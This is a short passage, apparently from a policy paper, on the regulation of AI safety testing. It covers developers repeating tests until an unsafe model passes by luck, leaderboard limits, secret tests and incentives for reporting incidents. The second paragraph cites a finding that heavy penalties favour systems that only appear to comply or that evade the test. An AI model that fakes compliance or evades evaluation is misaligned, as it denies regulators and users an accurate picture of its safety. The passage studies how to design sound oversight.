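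Testing before release can prevent harm altogether, but developers may be able to repeat the test. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tests 27 unsafe versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 75%. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish every result and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. A safety regulator could adopt the same rules.

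Lo and Zhao found that when evaluation is imperfect, a moderate penalty for failing can favour real compliance, while a very heavy one favours systems that only appear to comply or that evade the test. Better tests would allow stronger penalties. Evaluators could also keep some tests secret and repeat others after release, when they are harder for a model to predict.

Incident reporting would give insurers and regulators the data they lack and let them pool reports of small faults that no single customer could recognise, like the extra copies in Ely and Szentes's model. But if every report is likely to lead to a lawsuit, the safest course for a developer is not to search its records. A regulator could reverse that incentive by punishing concealed incidents much more heavily than reported ones, if it had the right to search the records itself.
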